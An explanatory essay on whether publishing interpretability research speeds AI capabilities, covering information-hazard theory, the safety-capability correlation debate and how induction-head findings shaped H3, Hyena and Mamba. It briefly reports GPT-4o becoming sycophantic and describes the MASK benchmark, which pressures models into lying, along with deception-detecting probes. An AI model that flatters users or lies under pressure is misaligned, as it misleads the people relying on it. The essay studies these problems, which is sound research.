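# Information hazards in publishing interpretability methods and architectures for AI systems

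## Background: interpretability research and information hazards

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model computes internally, beyond what anyone can learn from its outputs. Many do this work to improve safety. They hope that developers who can follow how a model reaches its answers will catch faults that ordinary testing misses. They usually publish their findings in conference papers and on research forums, and often release their code.

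Developers who want stronger models also read interpretability papers. Since about 2022, some safety researchers have worried that these developers will use whatever helps capability to build more powerful systems that nobody understands any better than the old ones. This risk is an example of an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier term for a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information.

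### What interpretability researchers study and publish

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest case a layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the layer's weights, and f is a fixed, simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. Once training has ended the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input.

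A large model has billions of weights. A training procedure starts them at random values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors on its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can print out every weight and activation and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. A model is opaque if its developers cannot explain its internal computation in useful detail.

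Interpretability researchers publish four kinds of thing that matter here.

Some interpretability papers describe mechanisms, which are regular ways that one set of a model's internal values produces another. The best-known example is the induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. It is a type of attention head, a component that lets a language model use earlier words in a text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. If the text is A B A B A, the head matches the last A to an earlier one, and the model predicts B.

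Other papers offer methods of analysis. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations h as a sum,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

in which the d's are fixed patterns drawn from a long learned list and nearly all the z's are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at which texts make a given z large and try to put a label on it. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the technique worked on models with billions of weights.

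Interpretable designs are architectures or training methods that researchers choose so that people can understand the resulting model. For example, weight-sparse training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit keeps only a few connections and a person has some chance of tracing a computation through them.

Finally, researchers release tools for evaluating models, such as benchmarks and probes. A benchmark sets tasks for a model and scores its answers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a layer's internal activations. Early probes tested whether activations contained information about grammar or sentence length, and safety researchers would now like probes that reliably detect deception.

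These categories overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a method of analysis in a research project and an evaluation tool when a company runs it as a check before deployment. Distinguishing the categories is still useful because a developer can do quite different things with a fact about existing models, instructions for building new ones, and a ready-made measurement tool.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, such as a wrong interpretation that gives a company misplaced confidence in its model. It also leaves open whether the information does more harm than good. Bostrom did not weigh the harms he catalogued against the benefits of knowledge, and he thought that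 in many cases the best response was to ignore the hazard.

Nick Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information is transferred and by what harm it does. Three of his modes of transfer apply to interpretability research.

A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the nearest equivalents are the weights of a trained model and the code that produced it. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a prepared reader to work out the details. Bostrom noted that the idea of a fission bomb alone could be enough to guide a suitably equipped developer, and that sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes imitation more likely. A short description of what induction heads do might similarly guide an engineer designing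 a rival to the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models.

An attention hazard can arise even from information that is already public. Somebody looking for a way to do harm must search through a huge number of possibilities, and any publication that singles out a promising area shortens the search. Bostrom had adversaries in mind, but the same reasoning applies to developers who mean no harm. They too have far more possible changes to a model than they can test, and a paper that identifies the component responsible for a useful ability narrows their search. Bostrom added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer from the secrecy that there is something worth finding.

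The closest of Bostrom's categories to this harm is the development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge leads to greater technological capability, which then has bad consequences whoever holds it. He distinguished this from the competitiveness hazard, in which information strengthens a particular rival. Publishing interpretability research can involve both. If a cautious laboratory publishes a result that helps a careless competitor gain ground, the laboratory has suffered a competitiveness hazard. If every developer gains and the whole field reaches dangerous systems sooner, that is a development hazard, which is what most safety researchers in this debate worry about.

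One hazard in Bostrom's typology, the norm hazard, is a reason against withholding results. It includes the danger that convenient exceptions weaken the habit of truthful, open reporting. A field that starts to withhold results runs that risk, even if doing so improves safety.

### Ideas and artefacts

The difference between data and ideas matters in practice because researchers can control the two to very different degrees. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane observes that AI is unusual among sciences because its researchers build the objects they study, and other people can put those objects to use. A paper on a new model often comes with the code and all the parameter values, which anyone can download and adapt.

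A laboratory that worries about releasing a model has several options short of secrecy. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the weaker versions. It offered the successor, GPT-3, through an interface that let people use the model without having a copy of it. A laboratory loses this kind of control once others have the model's files, and it can lose control earlier if outsiders rebuild the model, as eventually happened with GPT-2.

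Ideas are much harder to control. Shevlane writes that under the customs of conference publication, nobody owns the knowledge in a paper. Its authors can ask for a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the idea, unless they have another arrangement, such as a patent. Withdrawing the paper would not help much either, since a reader who remembers the method can program it from scratch.

Released model weights give a working system to anyone with suitable hardware, including people who could never have trained it. An architectural idea is most useful to an organisation that already has engineers and a lot of computing power. Much of what interpretability researchers publish is ideas, so the readers who matter most in this debate are well-resourced AI developers.

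### Capability externalities, counterfactual effects and differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, used the term "capability externality" for a worrying side effect of research, a gain in general AI capability that results from work done for another purpose. In their example, a researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. The researcher might arrive at model B, which is safer by that measure and no more capable, or at model C, which is safer and also better at tasks in general. Model C's additional general ability is a capability externality.

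Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by getting more answers right, which also makes it more capable. They suggest that researchers who want a clearer gain in safety should work on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. They regard the effect of capability on safety as mixed rather than simply bad, because a more capable model may avoid some failures and cause others.

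Their practical advice was that researchers with a new safety technique should report both how much it improves the safety measure and how it affects a measure such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. This works well for research that changes a model, but most interpretability findings do not. The discovery of induction heads, for example, did not change any existing model, so a test on the day of publication would have shown no externality. Any effect on capability had to come later, through what readers did with the finding, and an author cannot measure that in advance.

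It is also easy to overstate what a publication caused. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that a paper describes a trick that makes training cheaper, and that another laboratory would have found the same trick four months later. The paper has then brought cheaper training forward by only four months. The same reasoning applies to safety benefits. If another group was about to release an equivalent tool for inspecting models, publication only makes such a tool available slightly sooner.

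Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capability, whatever the speed of either alone. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set out a general policy along these lines, in which governments and funders would try to bring forward technologies that reduce a risk and delay those that increase it. For example, developing low-emission energy early limits climate change. The paper's announcement traces the concept to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The policy is useful only where people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

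By this standard, an interpretability paper can have a capability externality and still be worth publishing. If it brings useful safety techniques forward by a year and stronger models forward by a month, it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this kind of reasoning, though they advise especially cautious researchers to avoid capability externalities altogether.

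### The argument in five premises

With these terms the worry about a given publication can take the form of an argument:

1. The publication contains something that helps developers to build stronger models.
2. Developers can separate that part from the transparency.
3. They have reason to take it and leave the transparency behind.
4. They would not soon have found it themselves.
5. The resulting harm outweighs the safety benefit of publishing.

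Publication does more harm than good if all five conditions hold, but the argument fails if any one of them is false.

If the first premise is false, there is nothing to exploit. If the second is false, a developer who wants the stronger model must also accept an understandable one, which safety researchers would welcome. How hard it is to separate the performance gain from the interpretability depends on what the researchers have published. A finding about mechanisms is easy to separate, since a developer can use a fact about old models in a new model that nobody can interpret. For an interpretable design, it is an open question whether the part that improves performance would work without the part that makes the model understandable.

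The third premise is about motives. Keeping a design understandable may require extra computing power or make it perform somewhat worse, and this burden is its interpretability cost. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to drop the transparency if the cost is high, but may well keep it if the cost is close to zero or if customers and regulators ask for it. When the second and third premises both hold, the likely result is a transfer, the outcome safety researchers fear most, in which an idea from an interpretable model or tool is reused in an opaque and more capable one.

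The fourth premise concerns the counterfactual effect of holding a paper back. If several laboratories were about to make the same discovery, withholding the paper achieves little, and its authors lose the benefits of openness.

The fifth point assumes that stronger opaque models are dangerous, and anyone who rejects that assumption will reject the argument whatever the evidence on the other four. It also requires an estimate of how much publication helps safety. In the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) list the main benefits: outsiders can build on the work, newcomers can enter the field more easily, and authors take more care over results that other people will check.

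The premises also depend on one another. Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it will also help capabilities. If so, the publications that most clearly satisfy the first premise also have the largest benefit to weigh against the harm in the fifth, so a strong case for the first premise weakens the case for the fifth. Each paper also needs its own assessment, since the argument may fail at different steps for a probe and a new architecture.

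Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people defeat its safeguards, but this is a different hazard because it concerns misuse of an existing model.

### How the debate began

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about safety research in general, but the dispute over interpretability grew out of a specific case. In December 2022, researchers presented H3, a language-model architecture whose design drew partly on work on induction heads. The team behind a follow-up called Hyena also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. Some people in AI safety noticed the citations and expressed alarm on Twitter. Chan later recalled, in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that this reaction had led to his discussion with Hobbhahn and was one of the reasons they wrote their post.

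Hobbhahn and Chan's post appeared in spring 2023. They had confirmed with the people who wrote two recent capability papers that the induction-head work was a core motivation. They proposed that researchers choose the audience for a result according to its risk, and they included opinions from several colleagues, who disagreed sharply. One, signed Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all such work. Another, Lucius, replied that interpretability had done little for capability only because it was still so poor, and that the field should prepare for secrecy before it succeeded. Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability should be singled out, since any basic research on machine learning raises the same worry and other safety techniques had already had far larger effects.

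*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how its author considered the downsides of publishing mostly theoretical until coming across the H3 paper some time after its release. The example led the author to take them more seriously, even though neither H3 nor Hyena seemed likely to bring powerful AI much closer.

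## Does understanding a model also make it easier to improve?

The case against publishing assumes that developers can use interpretability research to build stronger models. Hardly anyone disputes that this has happened at least once. People disagree about whether it happens so regularly that researchers should expect any good interpretability work to advance capabilities as a side effect.

### The claim that safety and capability benefits rise together

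Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected in 2023, gave the strongest version. On his view, people who understand a network better become better at aligning it (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) and also better at improving it, in roughly fixed proportion. If u stands for how well researchers understand a network, then

safety benefit ≈ a · u and capability benefit ≈ b · u

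where a and b are both well above zero. More understanding raises both, and nobody can have one without the other.

Bushnaq suggested that, for alignment, researchers should understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C that performs about as well as GPT-2, without using any numerical optimisation. He expected that people who could do this would also see how to build something far better. He argued that engineers had found present architectures largely by guesswork, and he saw little sign that these are near the limit of what existing hardware and data allow.

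The claim allows for exceptions, since some insights may help safety more than capability. But a commenter in the same discussion doubted that anyone could identify these in advance, because it often takes the field years to find all of an insight's uses.

Hobbhahn and Chan held a milder view, thinking proportionality likely but expecting projects to differ enough to justify judging each one separately. They described three routes from interpretability to capability. First, a researcher may stumble directly on a change that makes networks better, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had done so. Second, a finding may give somebody else the idea for a new design. Third, a tool may speed up ordinary engineering. A developer who can see whether a network has learned a particular concept doesn't have to infer this from the outputs, so each round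 of fine-tuning takes less time. In 2023, only the second route had clear examples, which were the architectures that drew on induction heads.

### Replies to the claim

One reply is that most capability gains have come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, rather than from a detailed understanding of a network's internals, as Hobbhahn and Chan themselves conceded. A related argument appeals to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. If developers mainly progress by scaling up, an explanation of some internal mechanism would not help them much.

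Potts (2025) answers in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that a change informed by interpretability need not be an elaborate hand-built one. Researchers can study where a model fails and find a simple change that scales better than what they had before. This seems right and weakens the appeal to Sutton, though it does not show that such changes are common.

Other participants in the 2023 discussion argued that research not aimed at improving performance rarely does so by accident. Many people are trying directly to get more out of training and find it hard, so somebody studying why a toy network learned to add is unlikely to beat them without trying. An opponent pointed to the physicists who worked on nuclear fission without any thought of weapons. That example shows that such accidents can matter enormously, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they happen.

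Stephen Casper made a different point, that many interpretability techniques make models worse at their tasks. He listed methods that force a network to keep concepts separate, divide it into modules, pass its information through a bottleneck or compress it. He allowed for exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures. His objection applies only to techniques that alter a model. A paper that explains how an existing model works doesn't change that model's performance, and readers can use the explanation however they like. Casper's objection therefore doesn't address what worried people most, that a finding would give a capability researcher an idea.

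### Why a thin record settles little

Both sides can explain why interpretability had done so little for capability by 2023. Sceptics of the proportionality claim thought understanding and performance were mostly separate. Bushnaq thought the methods were still too poor to help with anything. In his equations, u was close to zero, so the capability benefit had to be close to zero too, whatever the value of b.

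Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose that while methods are poor, a paper has a 2% chance of producing a visible capability gain if Bushnaq is right and a 0.5% chance if he is wrong. The probability that twenty papers produce no gain is then about 67% if he is right and 90% if he is wrong, so this result would favour the rival view by a factor of less than 1.4. Now suppose that methods have become powerful, and that the chance per paper is 30% if he is right and still 0.5% if he is wrong. The probability that five papers produce no gain is then 17% if he is right and 98% if he is wrong, a factor of nearly six. On these numbers, five papers without a gain from a strong field would be better evidence against his view than twenty from a weak one.

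Hobbhahn and Chan gave another reason for caution. They expected most findings to have little effect and a few to have very large effects, so somebody who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major result would do.

A clear safety success at scale, such as a method that reliably detects deception in the largest models, would distinguish between the two views. Bushnaq's claim would look right if performance teams quickly adopted the method, and wrong if several years passed without developers finding a use for it in raising performance. However, a company that improves its models with an interpretability tool need not disclose that it did so, so such use could go unnoticed.

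On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, nobody is close to passing Bushnaq's test with a language model of any useful size. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure in the field who argued in 2023 for publishing freely, now thinks that its most ambitious aim is probably dead. Researchers can now extract features from models with billions of weights, but Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, which they warn may widen as models grow. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing misses.

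Potts's account fits neither side well. He says interpretability has already improved models in many cases, but he cannot name a clear safety success. His example is the time OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the fault in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and a change to the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals revealed the problem beforehand or helped fix it.

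If Potts is right, the capability benefit has arrived before the safety benefit, which is worse for a cautious publisher than if the two had grown in strict proportion. But he defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies of attention that draw on intuition and experiment. Almost any engineer who looks closely at a model before changing it is then doing interpretability, so interpretability almost certainly helps capability. We can infer little from this about the papers that safety researchers hesitate to publish.

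The argument that accidents are rare is also weaker than it was in 2023, because more of the field now aims to improve performance. Potts urges his colleagues to achieve more concrete improvements in models and to diversify away from safety. Goodfire, an interpretability company, promotes what it calls intentional design, in which developers guide training by understanding what the model is learning. It says it does not intend to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. Its early example is work on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Goodfire's account of its own programme is good evidence of what the company is trying to do, but only weak evidence that the programme works.

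### Recording two scores

The debate might make more progress if researchers measured the link between safety and capability, for example with the paired safety and capability scores that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommended.

The paper's worked example is anomaly detection, the ability of a model to flag inputs unlike those it was trained on. Across ordinary image classifiers, those with higher accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher who raises anomaly detection by making the classifier more accurate has therefore only moved along the existing trend, and the model is no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. Other methods lift anomaly detection without much change in accuracy. The useful quantity is the gain beyond the trend,

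excess safety gain = Δs − k · Δc

where Δs and Δc are the changes in the two scores and k is the amount by which safety normally rises for each extra point of capability.

Interpretability makes a model easier to improve when researchers turn an insight into an intervention. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests one such intervention as a remedy for lying. The benchmark pressures a model to lie, then asks about the same claim without pressure to establish what the model believes, and counts a contradiction between the two answers as a lie. The intervention compares the model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions and trains the model to shift its activations towards the honest pattern. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points on a small Llama 2 model and 13.1 on a larger one, while instructing the models to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points. These figures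 measure only changes in honesty. Finding out whether the technique also affects general capabilities would require comparing the same models' scores on general tests before and after the intervention.

### What correlations across models have shown

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the largest attempt to study the link, examined many models to find out whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability improvements as advances in safety.

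They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variance, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. For each one, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

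| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
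| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and training compute, and found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones. For example, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error are both standard measures of calibration, but across language models the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the calibration error had one of only 20.1%. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score also contains a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

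The models in that study are now old, but later work has mostly supported the finding that the answer depends on the property and on how researchers score it. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* reports a correlation of 87.3% between training compute and factual accuracy, but −59.9% between compute and honesty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It notes that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability considerably more than scaling alone would predict.

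*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. It compares two safety benchmarks for agents, one that tests whether a model recognises harmless records as harmless and one that tests whether it refuses to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between them was −64% across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 2% across 18. Of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. The choice of metric also mattered. On the records benchmark, models' balanced accuracy had a 71% correlation with a standard knowledge test, but their success on the harmless records alone had a 16% correlation with it. Figures such as the −31.4% for jailbreaks in the 2024 study therefore deserve some caution, while the correlations above 80% seem much more reliable.

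A safety score also depends on a judgement about what counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help to design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. The strongly negative result for biosecurity in the table likewise follows almost directly from scoring dangerous knowledge as unsafe.

None of these correlations measures interpretability itself. Ren and colleagues left transparency out, along with other areas that had no well-established benchmarks.

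### What a correlation says about one publication

Even a perfect correlation between capability and safety across models would not show how a particular paper affects either one. Suppose five models have capability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and safety scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Both scores rank the models in the same order, so the correlation is 100%, and each extra point of capability goes with an extra half point of safety. Three researchers each publish a paper and test its result on the middle model, which starts at 60 for capability and 50 for safety.

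| Publication | Change in capability | Change in safety | Safety gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that makes the model more honest | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| A better training recipe | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| An explanation of an internal mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honesty method has no measured side effect on capability, although the benchmark correlates perfectly with capability. The training recipe could be mistaken for safety research because it raised the safety score by ten points, but a more capable model would have shown the same gain anyway. The correlation was 100% in both cases, so it could not be used to distinguish the two methods. It reflects differences among existing models, which vary in many ways at once, including their size, their data and how much their developers spent on safety training.

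An explanation of a mechanism is harder to assess because it changes neither score. Suppose another laboratory uses it a year later to design a model with a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 65. The new model falls exactly on the old trend, so the correlation is still 100%. The paper has had a capability externality, but nobody could detect it from the correlation or from the two scores recorded on the day of publication.

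A correlation can warn people about a benchmark. When somebody claims a safety advance based on a higher TruthfulQA score, readers should ask how much of the increase comes from general ability. To test Bushnaq's claim, researchers would have to measure how much each of many interpretability techniques changes safety and capability, then see whether the techniques that help safety most also help capability most. They would still miss any benefit that came later through a reader's idea, unless they also traced what people did with particular findings.

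### Broad theories and targeted studies

If the link between safety and capability varies between pieces of work, researchers need a way to guess which work is riskier. Hobbhahn and Chan's rule of thumb was that foundational insights are the most dangerous, because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. They thought detection methods such as probes were safer, and that a paper identifying one more circuit of a familiar kind carried very little risk.

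Their example of a foundational question was superposition, the way networks appear to store more concepts than they have units by letting the concepts overlap. They thought a breakthrough here might help people interpret large models and also reduce the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. The effect on capabilities would depend heavily on the kind of solution, since a technique for separating the overlapping concepts after training would be less useful to a capability researcher than a theory of why transformers store them that way.

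One would expect this pattern because a theory of how networks compute applies to every network, including ones nobody has built yet, and designers can use it to decide what to change. A probe for deception in one model helps answer only one question about that model. Potts argues for broad theory on the grounds that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products in science and engineering, which is the outcome a cautious publisher fears.

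Research on a general question about learning does not necessarily help improve models. Nanda studied one such question, grokking, in which a small network suddenly begins to solve a problem long after memorising its training examples. Some people thought this study might improve capabilities in the long run. Nanda replied that it concerned toy models far from the frontier and that any effect would be indirect. He accepted that work on superposition might have externalities, but thought it worth doing anyway.

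Targeted work isn't always harmless either, because some safety properties are also what customers pay for. A study of why models hallucinate is narrow, but a developer who uses it to fix the fault gets a more accurate and more saleable product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argued that training on people's general preferences has the same problem, since users prefer smarter models. Nanda expected that using interpretability to help train models on human feedback would boost both capability and alignment, and he still wanted people to try it. A method for detecting when a model contradicts its own beliefs is less likely to improve capabilities, because a model can become more honest in that sense without learning anything new.

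## Interpretability findings that shaped later architectures

Evidence that a finding influenced later work has to come from individual cases, because benchmark scores cannot show what readers did with it. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) judged that interpretability had so far done little for capabilities, with a few exceptions: new architectures inspired by induction heads, a faster way of generating text that drew on the logit lens technique, and scaling laws. The architectures are the most extensively documented of these, and models released since 2023 have made them look more important than they did at the time.

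### How an induction head completes a repeated pattern

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position it computes a query, compares the query with a key at every earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two such heads in different layers can together continue a pattern, for example by predicting "Curie" when a text that has mentioned Marie Curie reaches the word "Marie" again.

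1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. The position of "Curie" now also holds the information that the preceding word was "Marie".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Marie" that matches any position whose preceding word was "Marie".
3. The position of "Curie" matches, so the head attends to it.
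4. The head copies "Curie" forward, and the model gives that word a higher probability of coming next.

A single-layer model cannot form an induction head, because the head relies on information that a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already moved. The circuit also works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), where memorized word pairs don't help.

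"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) argues that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The researchers measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. It improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. They considered the evidence strong for small attention-only models. For large models they had mainly correlations, which might have another explanation.

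Even the weaker evidence was useful to people designing architectures. Without proof that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, they could still suspect that an alternative to attention would be a poor language model if it could not copy a simple pattern.

### How H3's designers used the finding

Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its computing cost grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by reading a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size, the state:

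xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. By 2022 such models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason by measuring the accuracy of small two-layer models trained on each of two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model reads 30 tokens ending with a special marker and must reproduce the token that followed the same marker earlier. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, then sees a again and must answer 2.

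| Type of layer | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space layers lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember a token that came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens from different parts of a text. H3 supplies both with two state-space layers and two multiplications:

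output = Q ⊙ SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformations of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. In the example above, the shift layer stores recent tokens, so the model still has the token a when it reads 2. The multiplication by V passes 2 to the diagonal layer because the token before it was a. The diagonal layer keeps 2 in its state for the rest of the sequence, and the multiplication by Q outputs it when a appears again.

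The shift layer does much the same job as the previous-token head in a transformer. Fu and colleagues draw this connection in an appendix, where they work out how two attention layers solve associative recall and observe that the earlier one approximates a shift.

H3 also needs less compute than attention on long texts. For a text of N tokens, the fastest-growing part of H3's compute is proportional to N log N, compared with N² for attention. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens multiplies N² by 256 but N log N by about 22.

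The paper credits several sources besides the induction-head work. The layer's form is loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier approximation of attention that also keeps a running summary, and the diagonal layer comes from previous state-space research. The associative recall task comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on networks with rapidly changing weights, published six years before the induction-head study. That task alone could have revealed the weakness, but the weakness would have looked much milder, since Gated State Spaces scored 78% on it and barely beat guessing on the induction-head task.

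### What H3 gained on real text

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Attention layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | None | 24.9 |
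| Gated State Spaces | None | 24.0 |
| H3 | None | 21.0 |
| Transformer | All 12 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | Two | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | Two | 19.6 |

Among the models without attention, H3 was 3.0 points better than Gated State Spaces and came close to the transformer, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. The hybrids, which had two attention layers each, did best, but H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points. This is probably because the attention layers can do the recall themselves, so it matters less whether the other layers can.

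Earlier in 2022, *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces* (Mehta, Gupta and colleagues) had already interleaved state-space layers with transformer blocks. It introduced its layer as an application of recent work on gated activation functions. This weakens the case that induction heads were responsible for the later paper's most useful result.

Fu and colleagues scaled their hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters, where it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Models of this size depended on FlashConv, a new algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, for running state-space layers efficiently on graphics processors. H3 without attention did much worse on language-understanding tasks. At 125 million parameters, it averaged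 40.4%, compared with 50.8% for a comparable transformer and 53.9% for the hybrid.

### Hyena and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) relied on such tasks even more openly. It called induction and recall "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", made them harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added others such as counting and arithmetic. The paper's Hyena layer generalises H3. It alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using distance-dependent weights generated by a small neural network.

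On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The gain on real text was smaller. With 355 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a standard transformer, but needed about 18% less computation for training. Poli and colleagues did not test language models above a billion parameters. The ranking of different layers on the artificial tasks matched their ranking on the Pile, which is the paper's most relevant result for this debate. If that holds generally, a designer can use a test that takes little computation to decide which layers to try in a large training run.

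Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, identified a weakness that H3 and Hyena still had. The rule by which their layers pass information along the sequence is the same at every position, whatever the current token is, so they have trouble ignoring irrelevant material. Mamba lets some of its parameters depend on the input. In the simplest case this gives

gₜ = σ(linear function of xₜ)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

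where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the state and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If gₜ is near 0, the layer skips the token and keeps its memory. If gₜ is near 1, it replaces the memory with the new input.

Gu and Dao say they built Mamba on intuition from two tasks, induction heads and selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler scattered at random between them. On selective copying, H3 scored 57.0%, Hyena 30.1% and Mamba 99.8%. Earlier papers had argued that multiplications like those in H3 made a layer sensitive enough to content, but Gu and Dao found this explanation inadequate. On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

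These gains carried over to language. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a group of common-sense and reading tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at that size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion.

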